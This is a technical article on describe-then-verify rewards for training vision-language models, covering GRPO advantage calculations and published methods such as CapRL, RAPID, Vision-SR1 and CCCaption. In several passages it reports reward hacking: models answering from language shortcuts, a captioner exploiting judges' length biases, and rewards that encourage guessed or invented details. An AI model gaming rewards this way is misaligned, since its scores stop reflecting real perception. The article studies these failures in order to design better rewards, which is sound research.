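# Describe-then-verify rewards for training vision-language models

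## What the scheme is and what problem it addresses

A describe-then-verify reward is a method for training vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. During training, the model first describes an image and then answers a question about it. A second model or a set of rules checks the description, and the first model receives its full reward only if the description passes. Research groups published several such schemes in 2025 and 2026, under different names and with different kinds of check, and no single paper defines the family.

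The policy model is the model being trained. The description is its account of the image, and the verifier is whatever accepts or rejects that description.

### A worked example

Suppose the image is a bar chart of a company's quarterly revenue, in millions: 40 in the first quarter, 55 in the second, 70 in the third and 60 in the fourth. The question is which quarter had the highest revenue. The policy model writes that revenue was 40, 55, 70 and 68, and answers "the third quarter". The answer is right, but the model misread the fourth-quarter bar, which shows 60. If it had read that bar as 71, its answer would have been wrong.

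An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer and usually its format, so it gives this output 1, the same as a correct reading of all four bars. Under a describe-then-verify reward, a verifier with access to the chart compares the four values with the bars, finds the mismatch and rejects the description. The output then gets zero or partial reward, depending on the design. Real models produce such outputs too. *Do You See Me* (2025) found perception errors in 29.0% of the annotated correct answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in its test.

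Some of these errors are hallucinations, statements about things that the image does not contain. Another problem is the language shortcut, in which a model reaches the right answer from cues in the question or from prior knowledge, without perceiving the image correctly. The usual test is to remove the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, using free-form questions from ViRL39K, a public training corpus for vision-language models. Google's Gemma-3 answered 43.0% of them correctly with the images and 31.2% without. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports similar tests with text only or a blank image, and treats the result as a sign of hidden reward hacking, in which the model earns reward without doing the intended task.

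### From reward to update

Both rewards in the example belong to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples an output, a program compares the final answer with a known correct one, and training makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. The most common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. For each question, GRPO samples a group of complete outputs, or rollouts, often five or eight. It then compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, whereas the older algorithm PPO needs a separate estimate of how much reward to expect.

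The result of the comparison is the advantage. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, compute it for rollout $i$ in a group of $k$ as the reward minus the group mean:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j$$

Training raises the probability of a rollout's text if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Here is a group of four rollouts for the revenue question, under an outcome-only reward and a hard gate, which gives no reward when the verifier rejects the description.

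| Rollout | Description | Answer | Outcome-only reward | Advantage | Hard-gate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accurate | right | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | one misread value | right | 1 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | accurate | wrong | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | one misread value | wrong | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |

Rollout B is the run from the worked example. Outcome-only training reinforces its misreading, but adding the gate makes the misreading less likely. In rollout C, training makes an accurate description less likely along with the faulty reasoning, because basic GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a rollout. The gate does not fix this. Deciding which part of an output a reward or penalty should change is called credit assignment.

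Some versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this within a related algorithm. In the table, the outcome-only advantages would become +1 and −1, and the gated ones about +1.73 and −0.58. The signs stay the same, but a rare success gets more weight.

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both right and wrong answers is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With five rollouts, that is 94% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 41% when $p$ is 0.9. Checking the descriptions can restore some of the lost signal. Suppose all five answers are right, but two follow from descriptions that misread the chart. An outcome-only reward makes all five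 advantages zero, while a hard gate, which sets the reward to zero when the description fails the check, gives +0.4 to the three rollouts with accurate descriptions and −0.6 to the other two.

### Describe, then verify

The first step needs little more than an instruction. In MoCA, Wang and colleagues prompt the policy model to alternate between two kinds of marked block, one only for listing or quoting details from the image and the other for planning and drawing conclusions. The training program can then extract the descriptive blocks and pass them to a verifier for the second step. The reward includes both the verifier's judgment and the check on the final answer.

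Designs vary most in what the verifier receives. A text-only reader gets the question and the description, but not the image, and tries to answer the question. A judge given the image compares the description with it. Rule-based verifiers compare the description with facts already recorded about the image.

Designers also choose what the verifier checks. A verifier that sees the image can look for false statements, missing details, or both. Its verdict can affect the reward in several ways. A summed reward adds separate scores for the description and the answer. With a gated reward, if the verifier rejects the description, a hard gate withholds all of the reward for the answer and a soft gate withholds part of it. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) uses a gate to skip the update to the model's reasoning when the model fails a checklist of simple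 questions about the image.

The scheme assumes that a written description fairly represents what the model perceives. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four vision-language models. Each model described an image without knowing the question, then answered from its own description alone. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points compared with answering from the image. This supports the assumption for the benchmarks they used, but some images, such as mazes, are hard to describe in words.

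### Faithful and sufficient

A description is faithful if its statements are true of the image. It is sufficient if someone could use it to answer the question correctly without seeing the image. A description can easily have one of these properties without the other.

The description in the worked example is sufficient but not faithful. Anyone who reads "40, 55, 70 and 68" will pick the third quarter, although one of the numbers is false. A different description of the same chart, "Four bars, one for each quarter, on an axis that starts at zero," is faithful because everything in it is true, but nobody could answer the question from it.

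The choice of verifier therefore determines which of these descriptions is rewarded. A text-only reader accepts the first, because it can work out the answer from it, and rejects the second. A judge that sees the image but checks only for false statements rejects the first and accepts the second. A text-only reader would have given the opening run its full reward despite the misread bar.

Whether a description is sufficient also depends on the question, while its faithfulness does not. The description with the misread bar is sufficient for one question, but it leads to the wrong answer when the question is how far revenue fell between the third and fourth quarters: 2 million instead of 10 million.

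Published designs and tests differ in whether they check a description for sufficiency, faithfulness or both. In MoCA, Wang and colleagues reward sufficiency by giving a description 1 if a text-only reader reaches the correct answer from it and 0 if not. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, uses a judge to check faithfulness. The judge receives the image, a human-verified reference description and the model's own description, with instructions not to consider whether the model's description contains enough information to solve the puzzle. *More Than the Final Answer* (2025) describes a reward that scores both properties. Neither is enough alone, because a model can stay faithful by writing almost nothing, and it can achieve sufficiency through answer leakage, which is putting the answer in the description instead of reporting what is visible.

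### Why perception needs its own check

The verifier would be unnecessary if rewarding correct answers also taught models to read images accurately. Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 100 GRPO steps each on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and rewarded only correct answers. The versions differed in what accompanied each question during training: the real diagram, a caption of it, nothing, or a plain gray canvas. They then tested all four models on the same 601 questions with the real diagrams.

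The untrained model scored 17.5%. Training with real diagrams added 23.8 points, training with no image added 13.7, and training with gray canvases added 12.5. A model that never saw a diagram during reinforcement learning therefore still achieved more than half of the improvement. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray canvases achieved 78% of the improvement from real diagrams. The models did use the diagrams at test time, since no version gained more than 5 points when tested without them.

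They also measured separate visual skills, using coordinate plots and similar images:

- In cued readout, a mark shows the model where to look, and it reads off the value.
- In find-and-bind, the question names a point, and the model has to locate it and read its coordinates.
- In discovery, the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", so the model must first work out which point that is.

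For the first two, pairs of images shared a question but differed in one fact, and a model scored only if it answered correctly for both images. A model that ignored the images and gave the same answer twice therefore scored zero.

Training on real diagrams raised cued readout by 14.3 points, and training on gray canvases raised it by 13.8. Find-and-bind rose 1.8 points with real diagrams, which counts as no change under the margin the researchers had set in advance, and fell 2.8 points with gray canvases. Discovery rose by 4 to 10 points in 3B models trained on ViRL39K, and the versions trained without images finished within 4 points of the version trained with them. The reliable gain was therefore in reading a value at a location the model had already been shown.

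In two longer runs of 400 steps, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the find-and-bind score fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The longer training may not be the only cause, because those runs also changed the data filter and trained the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. The 7B model did better, gaining a small but real 3.5 points on find-and-bind after ordinary training with images.

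The second half of the study complicates the case for a verifier. Ye and colleagues built 2,880 training questions about coordinate plots that a model could almost never answer without seeing the plots, and trained the 7B model on them with an ordinary reward for correctness and format. Discovery on plots more crowded than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with gray canvases in place of the images produced almost none of the gain after 30 steps. Keeping the images but adding captions that often gave away the answer reduced the 30-step gain from 32.3 points to 12.0.

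An outcome-only reward can therefore teach perception if the model can't answer the question without reading the image correctly. This supports the idea behind describe-then-verify, that models learn to use the image when the reward requires it, but it also offers an alternative that needs no verifier. It is unknown how widely this alternative applies. The plots were synthetic, and training on them alone lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, although a mixture with one-third synthetic data avoided that loss. Nobody has yet shown how to build questions that require perception in large numbers for photographs and documents.

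Broader surveys are consistent with the geometry result, and *Perception-R1* (2025) is one of several papers to report that accuracy-only training left perception largely unchanged. Yang and colleagues measured what they call perceptual headroom, the share of a model's errors that disappear when a stronger model supplies a description of the image. Reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on benchmarks where this share was larger. Even on MathVista, a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning did for all four models.

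Other evidence separates perception and reasoning less clearly. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning mainly reduced the cases where both failed, so the two improved together. Many of the remaining errors were failures to combine them. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) documents a related fault, in which a model reads the image correctly and then contradicts its own reading. Checking the description can't catch this fault, because the description is correct.

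The strongest models of late 2026 still have trouble with perception. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, and perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%. The 73% partly reflects how the questions were chosen, since they grew out of prompts that at least one model had already failed, and 316 of the 544 include an image. But Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning at test time helped far less on visual questions than on text questions, which fits the conclusion of *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) that longer reasoning cannot make up for a misperceived image.

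### Earlier work

The scheme's components predate it. In caption-then-reason pipelines, one model captioned an image and a language model without access to the image answered questions from the caption. Microsoft researchers did this with GPT-3 in 2021 but did not use the answers to train the captioner. Separately, in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), Cho and colleagues trained a captioner by reinforcement learning, using as the reward a score from CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a text matches an image. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) used a similar score to train reasoning models, along with a reward for using the same keywords as a stronger model's description. But a similarity score rates the text as a whole, so a caption that gets one bar of a chart wrong can score almost as high as one that gets every bar right.

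## Checking the description with a reader that cannot see the image

The policy model describes the image, and a text-only reader answers the question from that description alone. A program then compares the reader's answer with the known correct one, and the description passes if they match.

For a question $q$ with correct answer $a^*$, the reward for a description $d$ is

$$r(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(q, d) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

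where $M(q, d)$ is the reader's answer.

Withholding the image from the reader makes this reward depend on the description. A reader that had the image could answer from it and ignore the description, so an empty description would pass as often as a detailed one. Checking the policy model's own final answer has the same weakness, because the model can still use the image while it answers.

The reader can also answer from the wording of the question or from general knowledge. If asked what color the stop sign is, it will answer "red" whatever the description contains. Every description in the group then passes, so the question provides no training signal.

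Three designs from 2025 differ in which model reads the description and what task it is given. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a captioning model and has a separate language model answer multiple-choice questions from its captions. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RAPID, originally named RACRO, in which a reasoning model tries to solve one mathematics or science problem from each description. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents Vision-SR1, which needs no other model because the policy model rereads its own description.

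| | CapRL | RAPID | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader during training | separate 3B language model | separate 7B reasoning model | the policy model |
| Questions | one or more multiple-choice questions per image | one problem | one question |
| Policy model knows the question when describing | no | yes | yes |

### Choosing the questions

CapRL's images come from the web and from public collections, so most have no questions. Xing and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B write five multiple-choice questions for each image. They then had the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B try each question several times, both with the image and without it. They kept a question only if the small model usually answered it correctly with the image and usually failed without it. About 75,000 images still had questions after this step.

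The filter removes questions like the one about the stop sign. To measure its value, Xing and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 examples that passed the filter and another on 20,000 that failed. The second model scored 1.1 points lower on average. They attribute the small gap to the filter's strictness, since many of the rejected questions revealed little about their answers. The filter also discards questions about details that a 3B model can't see, which may be the most useful ones for training a better captioner.

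CapRL's reward is the reader's average accuracy over $N$ draws from the image's questions, with the answer options in a new order each time:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k(d)$$

Here $r_k(d)$ is 1 if the reader answers the $k$-th draw correctly and 0 if not. A description that leads to six right answers in eight draws scores 0.75. The shuffling matters because language models tend to favor certain option positions, so a description can pass or fail a single draw by chance. The trained captioner averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks with one draw per description and 48.4 with four. Using eight draws gave no further gain.

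The number of different questions per image matters less. One question raised the same average from 40.6 to 48.0, and two or three raised it to 48.5, so one good question can provide most of the benefit.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to check by matching a letter, but the reader can guess them. *AVCap* (2026), a captioning method for video with sound, uses open questions, whose answers are harder to guess but also harder to check. A model answers each question in fewer than 20 words, relying only on the caption and using its exact terms.

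RAPID takes its questions from ViRL39K, which has 38,870 problems with known answers, so no new questions have to be written. The earlier test with Gemma-3 showed that a model can answer many of these problems without the image, so RAPID probably rewards some descriptions that the reader did not need.

### General and question-specific descriptions

CapRL's policy model has to describe whatever someone might ask about because it never sees the questions, while RAPID's policy model sees the problem first and can concentrate on the relevant details.

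Gou and colleagues compared general captions with question-specific descriptions in a system that also gives the reader the policy model's tentative solution. Before training on descriptions, general captions worked better, probably because Qwen2.5-VL had already been trained on ordinary captioning. After training, question-specific descriptions worked better, with an average of 53.2 on seven reasoning benchmarks against 51.1 for general captions. The reward for question-specific descriptions rose steadily during training, while the reward for general captions fluctuated without lasting growth.

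CapRL's general captions improved even with one question per image, so the number of questions can't explain the difference, but the kind of question may. A geometry problem often depends on one length or label that a general description can easily omit, and the reader may fail at the mathematics even when the description is complete. CapRL keeps only questions that a small model can answer from the image, which makes the reader's success a more reliable measure of the description.

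When the policy model sees the question, it can write a solution where the description should be. Gou and colleagues had to deduct 0.1 from the reward of any successful output that contained no description.

### What a separate reader achieves

Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with CapRL and tested its captions using Prism, in which a fixed text-only model answers benchmark questions from captions. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 39.9 to 48.3, the same as with the 72B model's captions. Gains were largest on images with a lot of text and numbers. Accuracy on infographics rose from 40.2% to 64.8%, but accuracy on MathVision's competition problems rose only from 22.6% to 23.4%.

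Prism closely resembles the training reward, and its reader here was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so high scores show that the captioner learned what it was trained to do. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) also uses this protocol, with the same text-only model for every method it compares on five benchmarks.

A second experiment provides more independent evidence that the captions are useful beyond Prism's test. Xing and colleagues used CapRL captions as pretraining data for new vision-language models, then evaluated those models on 12 ordinary benchmarks with access to the images. To isolate the effect of the captions, they recaptioned the images in two existing datasets. The average score rose from 56.7 to 58.7 with ShareGPT4V-1M and from 57.1 to 59.9 with DenseFusion-1M.

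They also trained the same captioner with rewards from models that take the image as input and grade the caption. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the Prism average was 42.5. With UnifiedReward, a model built to score outputs, it was 38.4, lower than the untrained captioner's score. One judge favored long captions and the other short ones, and the captioner exploited both preferences. But both judges were small, so the comparison does not show how a stronger judge would do.

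RAPID keeps the separate reader after training, so its headline result combines several changes. On its own, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 42.0 on the seven reasoning benchmarks. The full system, with Qwen3-8B as the reader, averaged 53.2. Gou and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Configuration | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 42.0 | |
| Its description and tentative solution go to Qwen3-8B | 47.5 | +5.5 |
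| Answer-only training for the tentative solution | 50.5 | +3.0 |
| Training on descriptions with the text-only reader | 53.2 | +2.7 |

The describe-then-verify reward accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. When the policy model answered on its own, without a separate reader, training on descriptions lowered its average from 45.9 to 44.7. Gou and colleagues attribute this drop to slight forgetting and report that a further round of answer-only training repairs it. They picked the best checkpoints by their scores on the same seven benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of all the trained versions somewhat.

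A more capable reader is not always a better verifier. RAPID's 7B policy model scored 51.9 when trained with rewards from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 53.2 with the reasoning model R1-Distilled-7B, and 51.3 with the stronger Qwen3-8B. Gou and colleagues suspect that a strong reader can succeed with a short description, so it rewards descriptions that miss details, while a weak reader needs more help and so encourages long descriptions that even include faulty solutions. The caption lengths they recorded fit this account, but the differences in accuracy are small, and with a 3B policy model the scores for the three readers were within 0.8 points of each other.

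Changing the reader's input made a larger difference. When the training reader also received the tentative solution, the 7B system scored 49.5, lower than before any training on descriptions. The reader could copy the solution and ignore the description, much as a reader with the image could ignore it.

The improvement carries over to other readers. Gou and colleagues trained with R1-Distilled-7B and then paired the policy model with various language models. The advantage over a policy model without description training persisted or grew with stronger readers. A team can therefore replace the reader later without retraining the policy model.

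Running a reasoning model on every description makes training more expensive, although the total is small for the field. For the 7B model, 150 steps of description training took 260 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of $146. Answer-only training took 192 GPU-hours for 200 steps. Each description step therefore used about 1.8 times as many GPU-hours, even though it sampled four rollouts per question instead of eight.

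### Extending the questions to video

A video description has to convey when things happen as well as what they are. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, add questions about time to CapRL's method, such as when a man first opens a door. The reader can answer these only if the description includes timestamps or a clear order of events. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{len}}$$

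where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reader's accuracy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Half of the format reward depends on the share of valid timestamps, and the other half on whether they are in chronological order. The length reward is 1 for descriptions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Without it, the model kept adding text in the hope of covering more questions, and more than 30% of its outputs hit the length limit and broke off.

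Training starts with images, using the accuracy and length rewards, then moves to videos. Training in this order gave an average score of 26.1 on three video benchmarks, compared with 25.0 for training on videos alone.

Yang and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-VL-4B on about 100,000 image questions and 20,000 video questions. The model's average on a video version of Prism rose from 41.2 to 47.5, above the 46.0 of Qwen3-VL-235B, a model almost 60 times its size. Training with a judge that could see the images instead raised the average to 44.7. On TimeLens-Bench, which tests whether a reader can tell from the description when an event occurred, the score rose from 10.4 to 21.4. The trained model's descriptions were also better pretraining data than GPT-4o's. Molmo2-4B, an open video model, averaged 45.9 on eight benchmarks after further training on them, compared with 39.6 after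 training on GPT-4o's descriptions of the same videos.

### When the policy model reads its own description

Vision-SR1 runs the policy model twice. In the first pass, the model receives the image and the question and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second pass, it receives the question and the description without the image, and writes new reasoning and a new answer. A correct answer in the first pass earns the answer reward, and a correct answer in the second earns the description reward.

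Li and colleagues trained on about 47,000 examples from 24 public datasets. Their baseline is Vision-R1, an earlier method that rewards only answers and format, retrained on the same examples. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks of general visual understanding, mathematics and hallucination.

| Base model | Before training | Answer-only baseline | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
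| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The gain over answer-only training is consistent but small compared with the gain from reinforcement learning itself, except on MiMo-VL. Some gains on spatial reasoning are much larger. On OmniSpatial, the 7B Qwen model scored 44.2 with Vision-SR1 and 31.1 with the baseline, but the gap for MiMo-VL was only 2.3 points.

Li and colleagues also tested whether writing a description is enough to produce the gain, by training models that had to use the same format but earned no reward for the description. These models averaged 47.6 at 3B and 50.3 at 7B, close to the answer-only baseline, so the format alone did little. At 7B, more than half of the difference between this version and the full method comes from one benchmark, VisNumBench, which tests estimates of number and quantity. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level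 knowledge, the version without the description reward scored higher, at 42.8 against 40.7.

It is less clear that the reward works by improving descriptions. In the first version of the method, Li and colleagues added the rewards together:

$$r = r_{\text{visual}} + r_{\text{ans}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{format}}$$

GRPO then turned the sum into one advantage for the whole first-pass output. When a description passed the check in the second pass, training made it more likely, along with the reasoning and answer that followed it. The version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, gives each pass its own advantage.

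The effect of that change depends on which tokens each advantage updates. In the second pass, the model writes only reasoning and an answer, because the description is already in its prompt. An advantage applied to that output trains the model to reason from text, but does not directly make sufficient descriptions more likely or insufficient ones less likely. It may affect descriptions indirectly, because the two passes share the same weights, but nothing directs that effect toward better descriptions.

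Suppose two of four rollouts answer correctly in the first pass, and only one of those two also succeeds in the second. The other has the right answer but an insufficient description, as a language shortcut would. Ignoring the format reward, the four summed rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and this rollout's advantage is +0.25. With separate advantages, it gets +0.50 for the first pass and −0.25 for the second. If each advantage updates only its own pass, the insufficient description receives the full +0.50, so training reinforces it more strongly than with summed rewards.

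The results on text-only benchmarks fit this reading. At 7B, Vision-SR1 beat the answer-only baseline by 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 2.1 on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH-500. Li and colleagues say that the self-reward implicitly rewards text-only reasoning. Their ablation removed the description reward and the separate advantages together, so it can't separate the benefit of better descriptions from that of practice at reasoning from text. They also found only a slight drop in how often a right answer followed an insufficient description. MoCA uses the same test and has to solve the same credit-assignment problem.

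When a model reads its own descriptions, the test also gets easier as it trains. The model gets better at answering from text, so the reward can rise even if the descriptions stay the same. CapRL and RAPID avoid this by keeping the reader fixed.

Vision-SR1 needs no second model in memory, but the extra pass lengthened training from 10.5 hours to 13, an increase of 24%. Li and colleagues also give the overhead as 10 to 15%, which would mean about 12 hours at most, so the measured times are safer for planning.

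### Sufficient only for the questions asked

Li and colleagues call a description faithful if the second pass reaches the right answer. This test shows only that the description is sufficient, as defined earlier, and only for the question the reader received.

Consider a photograph of a desk with a laptop and three mugs, two red and one blue. The blue mug is nearest the laptop. The policy model writes two descriptions:

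- **Description A:** "Four mugs stand on a desk beside a laptop, and a cat sleeps behind them. The blue mug is nearest the laptop."
- **Description B:** "Three mugs, two red and one blue, stand on a desk beside a laptop."

Description A miscounts the mugs and mentions a cat that isn't in the image. Everything in description B is true. The question is which color of mug is nearest the laptop. The reader correctly answers "blue" from A, so A passes. It has to guess from B and picks red because more of the mugs are red, so B fails. If these were the only two rollouts in the group, A's advantage would be +0.5 and B's would be −0.5, and training would make the false mention of a cat more likely.

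More questions can change the result:

| Question | Reader's answer from A | Reader's answer from B |
|---|---|---|
| Which color of mug is nearest the laptop? | blue (right) | red (wrong) |
| How many mugs are there? | four (wrong) | three (right) |
| How many animals are there? | one (wrong) | none (right) |
| Average reward | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The descriptions score the same on the first two questions. Only the third lowers the score of the description with the invented cat, and someone who writes questions while looking at the photograph has little reason to ask about animals. A set of questions that catches wrong counts and colors can therefore miss invented objects.

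Multiple-choice questions also encourage the policy model to guess. Suppose its best guess about a detail is right with probability $p$, and a question about that detail has four options. If the description includes the guess and the reader relies on it, the reader answers correctly with probability $p$. If the description omits the detail, the reader chooses at random and is right a quarter of the time. Including the guess therefore raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above 0.25. At $p = 0.4$, the expected score on that question rises from 0.25 to 0.40, even though the guess is wrong more often than right. If no question concerns the detail, including the guess does not lower the reward unless there is a penalty for length.

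This predicts descriptions that cover more and contain more errors, as CapRL++'s did in its video tests. On Dream-1K, a video description benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that recall (the share of the reference details that a description includes) rose from 33.4% to 45.4%, while precision (the share of its statements that the reference supports) fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. On the objects part of another benchmark, CaReBench, recall rose from 29.9% to 54.8% and precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. They point out that some of the lost precision may be true details that the references omit, but they also acknowledge occasional hallucinations.

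For images, the evidence on truthfulness is mixed. On HAT, a caption benchmark, Yang and colleagues report that factuality rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. *CCCaption* (2026), which adds a separate reward for correctness, found that the CapRL captioner hallucinated more than the model it started from, scoring 0.86 points lower. Both changes in truthfulness are small compared with the gain in coverage.

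### When to use this check

A text-only reader is a good choice when missing information is the main problem and questions with reliable answers are available. It suits charts, documents and infographics well because their content is easy to put into words and they contain exact values to ask about. It is a poor choice when every statement in the description must be true, or when the answer depends on a shape or layout that is hard to describe in text.

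Judging the caption as a whole tends to produce the opposite error, omission. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that rewards based on one overall score for a caption quickly reduced hallucinations but led captions to leave out many more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. A check against the image is therefore a better starting point for a designer who worries more about invented details than about omissions. A designer who wants to limit both needs to combine that check with the reader.

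Among the text-only designs, CapRL suits captioners whose output is used as training data or to answer questions that aren't known in advance. RAPID suits systems that pass the description to a separate reasoning model after training. Vision-SR1 is the easiest to add to an existing training run for a single model, but a team that wants better descriptions should check that the description reward applies to the description's own tokens.

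## Checking the description against the image or known facts

A verifier can test whether a description is faithful by comparing it with the image or with a list of facts about the image. For example, it can catch a description that mentions a cat when the image has none. A text-only reader, which answers questions using only the description, would miss this error unless a question concerned animals. Faithfulness checks range from one overall verdict by a model to fixed rules that compare a number in the description with a recorded one.

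### One verdict on the whole description

In the simplest version, a vision-language model judges the description against the image and returns a single verdict or score. *More Than the Final Answer* uses GPT-4o this way in its method, PeRL-VL. Nobody has to prepare questions or facts, so the check works on any image.

A pass-or-fail verdict is harsher on longer descriptions. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being true, a description with five statements is entirely true 77% of the time, and one with 20 statements only 36% of the time. The policy model can therefore pass more often by writing less. A graded score is more forgiving, but the judge has to decide how much one wrong number matters in an otherwise correct paragraph. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* argues that such scores are noisy because they depend heavily on phrasing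 and repetition. In CapRL's comparison, the captioner learned to exploit small judges' bias toward long or short captions, which supports that view.

### One verdict per claim

A judge has an easier task if it checks one statement at a time. In May 2026, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, described a method from Apple that has GPT-4o-mini split each caption into atomic claims, the shortest statements that can be true or false on their own. "A red car is parked on the left" becomes three claims: there is a car, it is red, and it is on the left. The same model marks each claim as verified or not. It also splits a reference caption, written in advance by GPT-5-mini, and checks which of its facts the new caption covers. This gives precision and recall scores like those in the CapRL++ video tests:

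$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims that pass}}{\text{all claims in the description}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference facts covered}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

A claim passes only if it is true and "pointable", meaning that a person could physically point to the thing in the image. For example, "a red door" is pointable, but "adds depth to the composition" fails even if nobody would dispute it.

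Suppose the photograph of the desk also shows a lamp and a notebook, and the reference lists eight facts: a laptop is on a desk, the desk is wooden, there are three mugs, two mugs are red, one is blue, the blue one is nearest the laptop, a lamp is on the left, and there is a notebook. The policy model's description contains ten claims.

| Claim | Verdict | Covers a reference fact |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop is on a desk | pass | yes |
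| The desk is wooden | pass | yes |
| The laptop is open | pass | no |
| There are four mugs | fail (false) | no |
| Two mugs are red | pass | yes |
| One mug is blue | pass | yes |
| The blue mug is nearest the laptop | pass | yes |
| A lamp is on the left | pass | yes |
| A cat sleeps behind the mugs | fail (false) | no |
| The arrangement creates a sense of calm | fail (not pointable) | no |

Seven of the ten claims pass, so precision is 0.70. The description covers six of the eight reference facts, so recall is 0.75. The model could raise its precision in two ways:

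| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Only the seven that pass | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Only "A laptop is on a desk" | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Precision alone gives the last two the same score, although one is useful and the other is almost empty. Training on precision also favors the short one, because it is easier to get right. If $k$ of a description's $n$ claims pass, adding a claim that has probability $p$ of passing changes the expected precision from $k/n$ to $(k+p)/(n+1)$, which is an increase only if $p$ is greater than $k/n$. For the ten-claim description, adding a claim raises the expected score only if that claim is more than 70% likely to pass. As the model drops its weaker claims, this threshold rises, until the safest choice is to state only the claim most likely to pass.

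Rewarding recall has the opposite effect. If the reward is the plain sum of the two scores, an extra claim about one of the eight reference facts changes it by $(p - 0.7)/11 + p/8$ on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above about 0.29. The model can then raise its reward with guesses that are more often wrong than right, much as it can on multiple-choice questions. The weights on the two scores therefore determine how sure the model must be before it mentions something.

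### What happens when one score is missing

*CCCaption* combines a claim check with the text-only reader described earlier. Four vision-language models wrote the questions, about ten per image. At each training step, the reader answers a sample of five, and its accuracy is the completeness reward. For the correctness reward, the training program splits the caption into at most five pieces, and Qwen3-VL-2B, the same small model that the policy starts from, scores each piece against the image. With the published weights, correctness makes up 95% of the total reward.

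Training with each reward alone gave the following results, where coverage is a reader's accuracy from the caption and correctness is a judge's score for the caption against the image:

| Training reward | ChartQA coverage | ChartQA correctness | OCRBench coverage | OCRBench correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
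| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On OCRBench, which tests the reading of text in images, rewarding correctness alone lowered coverage by almost ten points. The model became slightly more accurate by transcribing much less. There was no such loss on ChartQA, so the effect depends on the images. Over nine benchmarks, the full method raised average coverage from 50.1 to 52.8 but average correctness only from 70.2 to 70.6.

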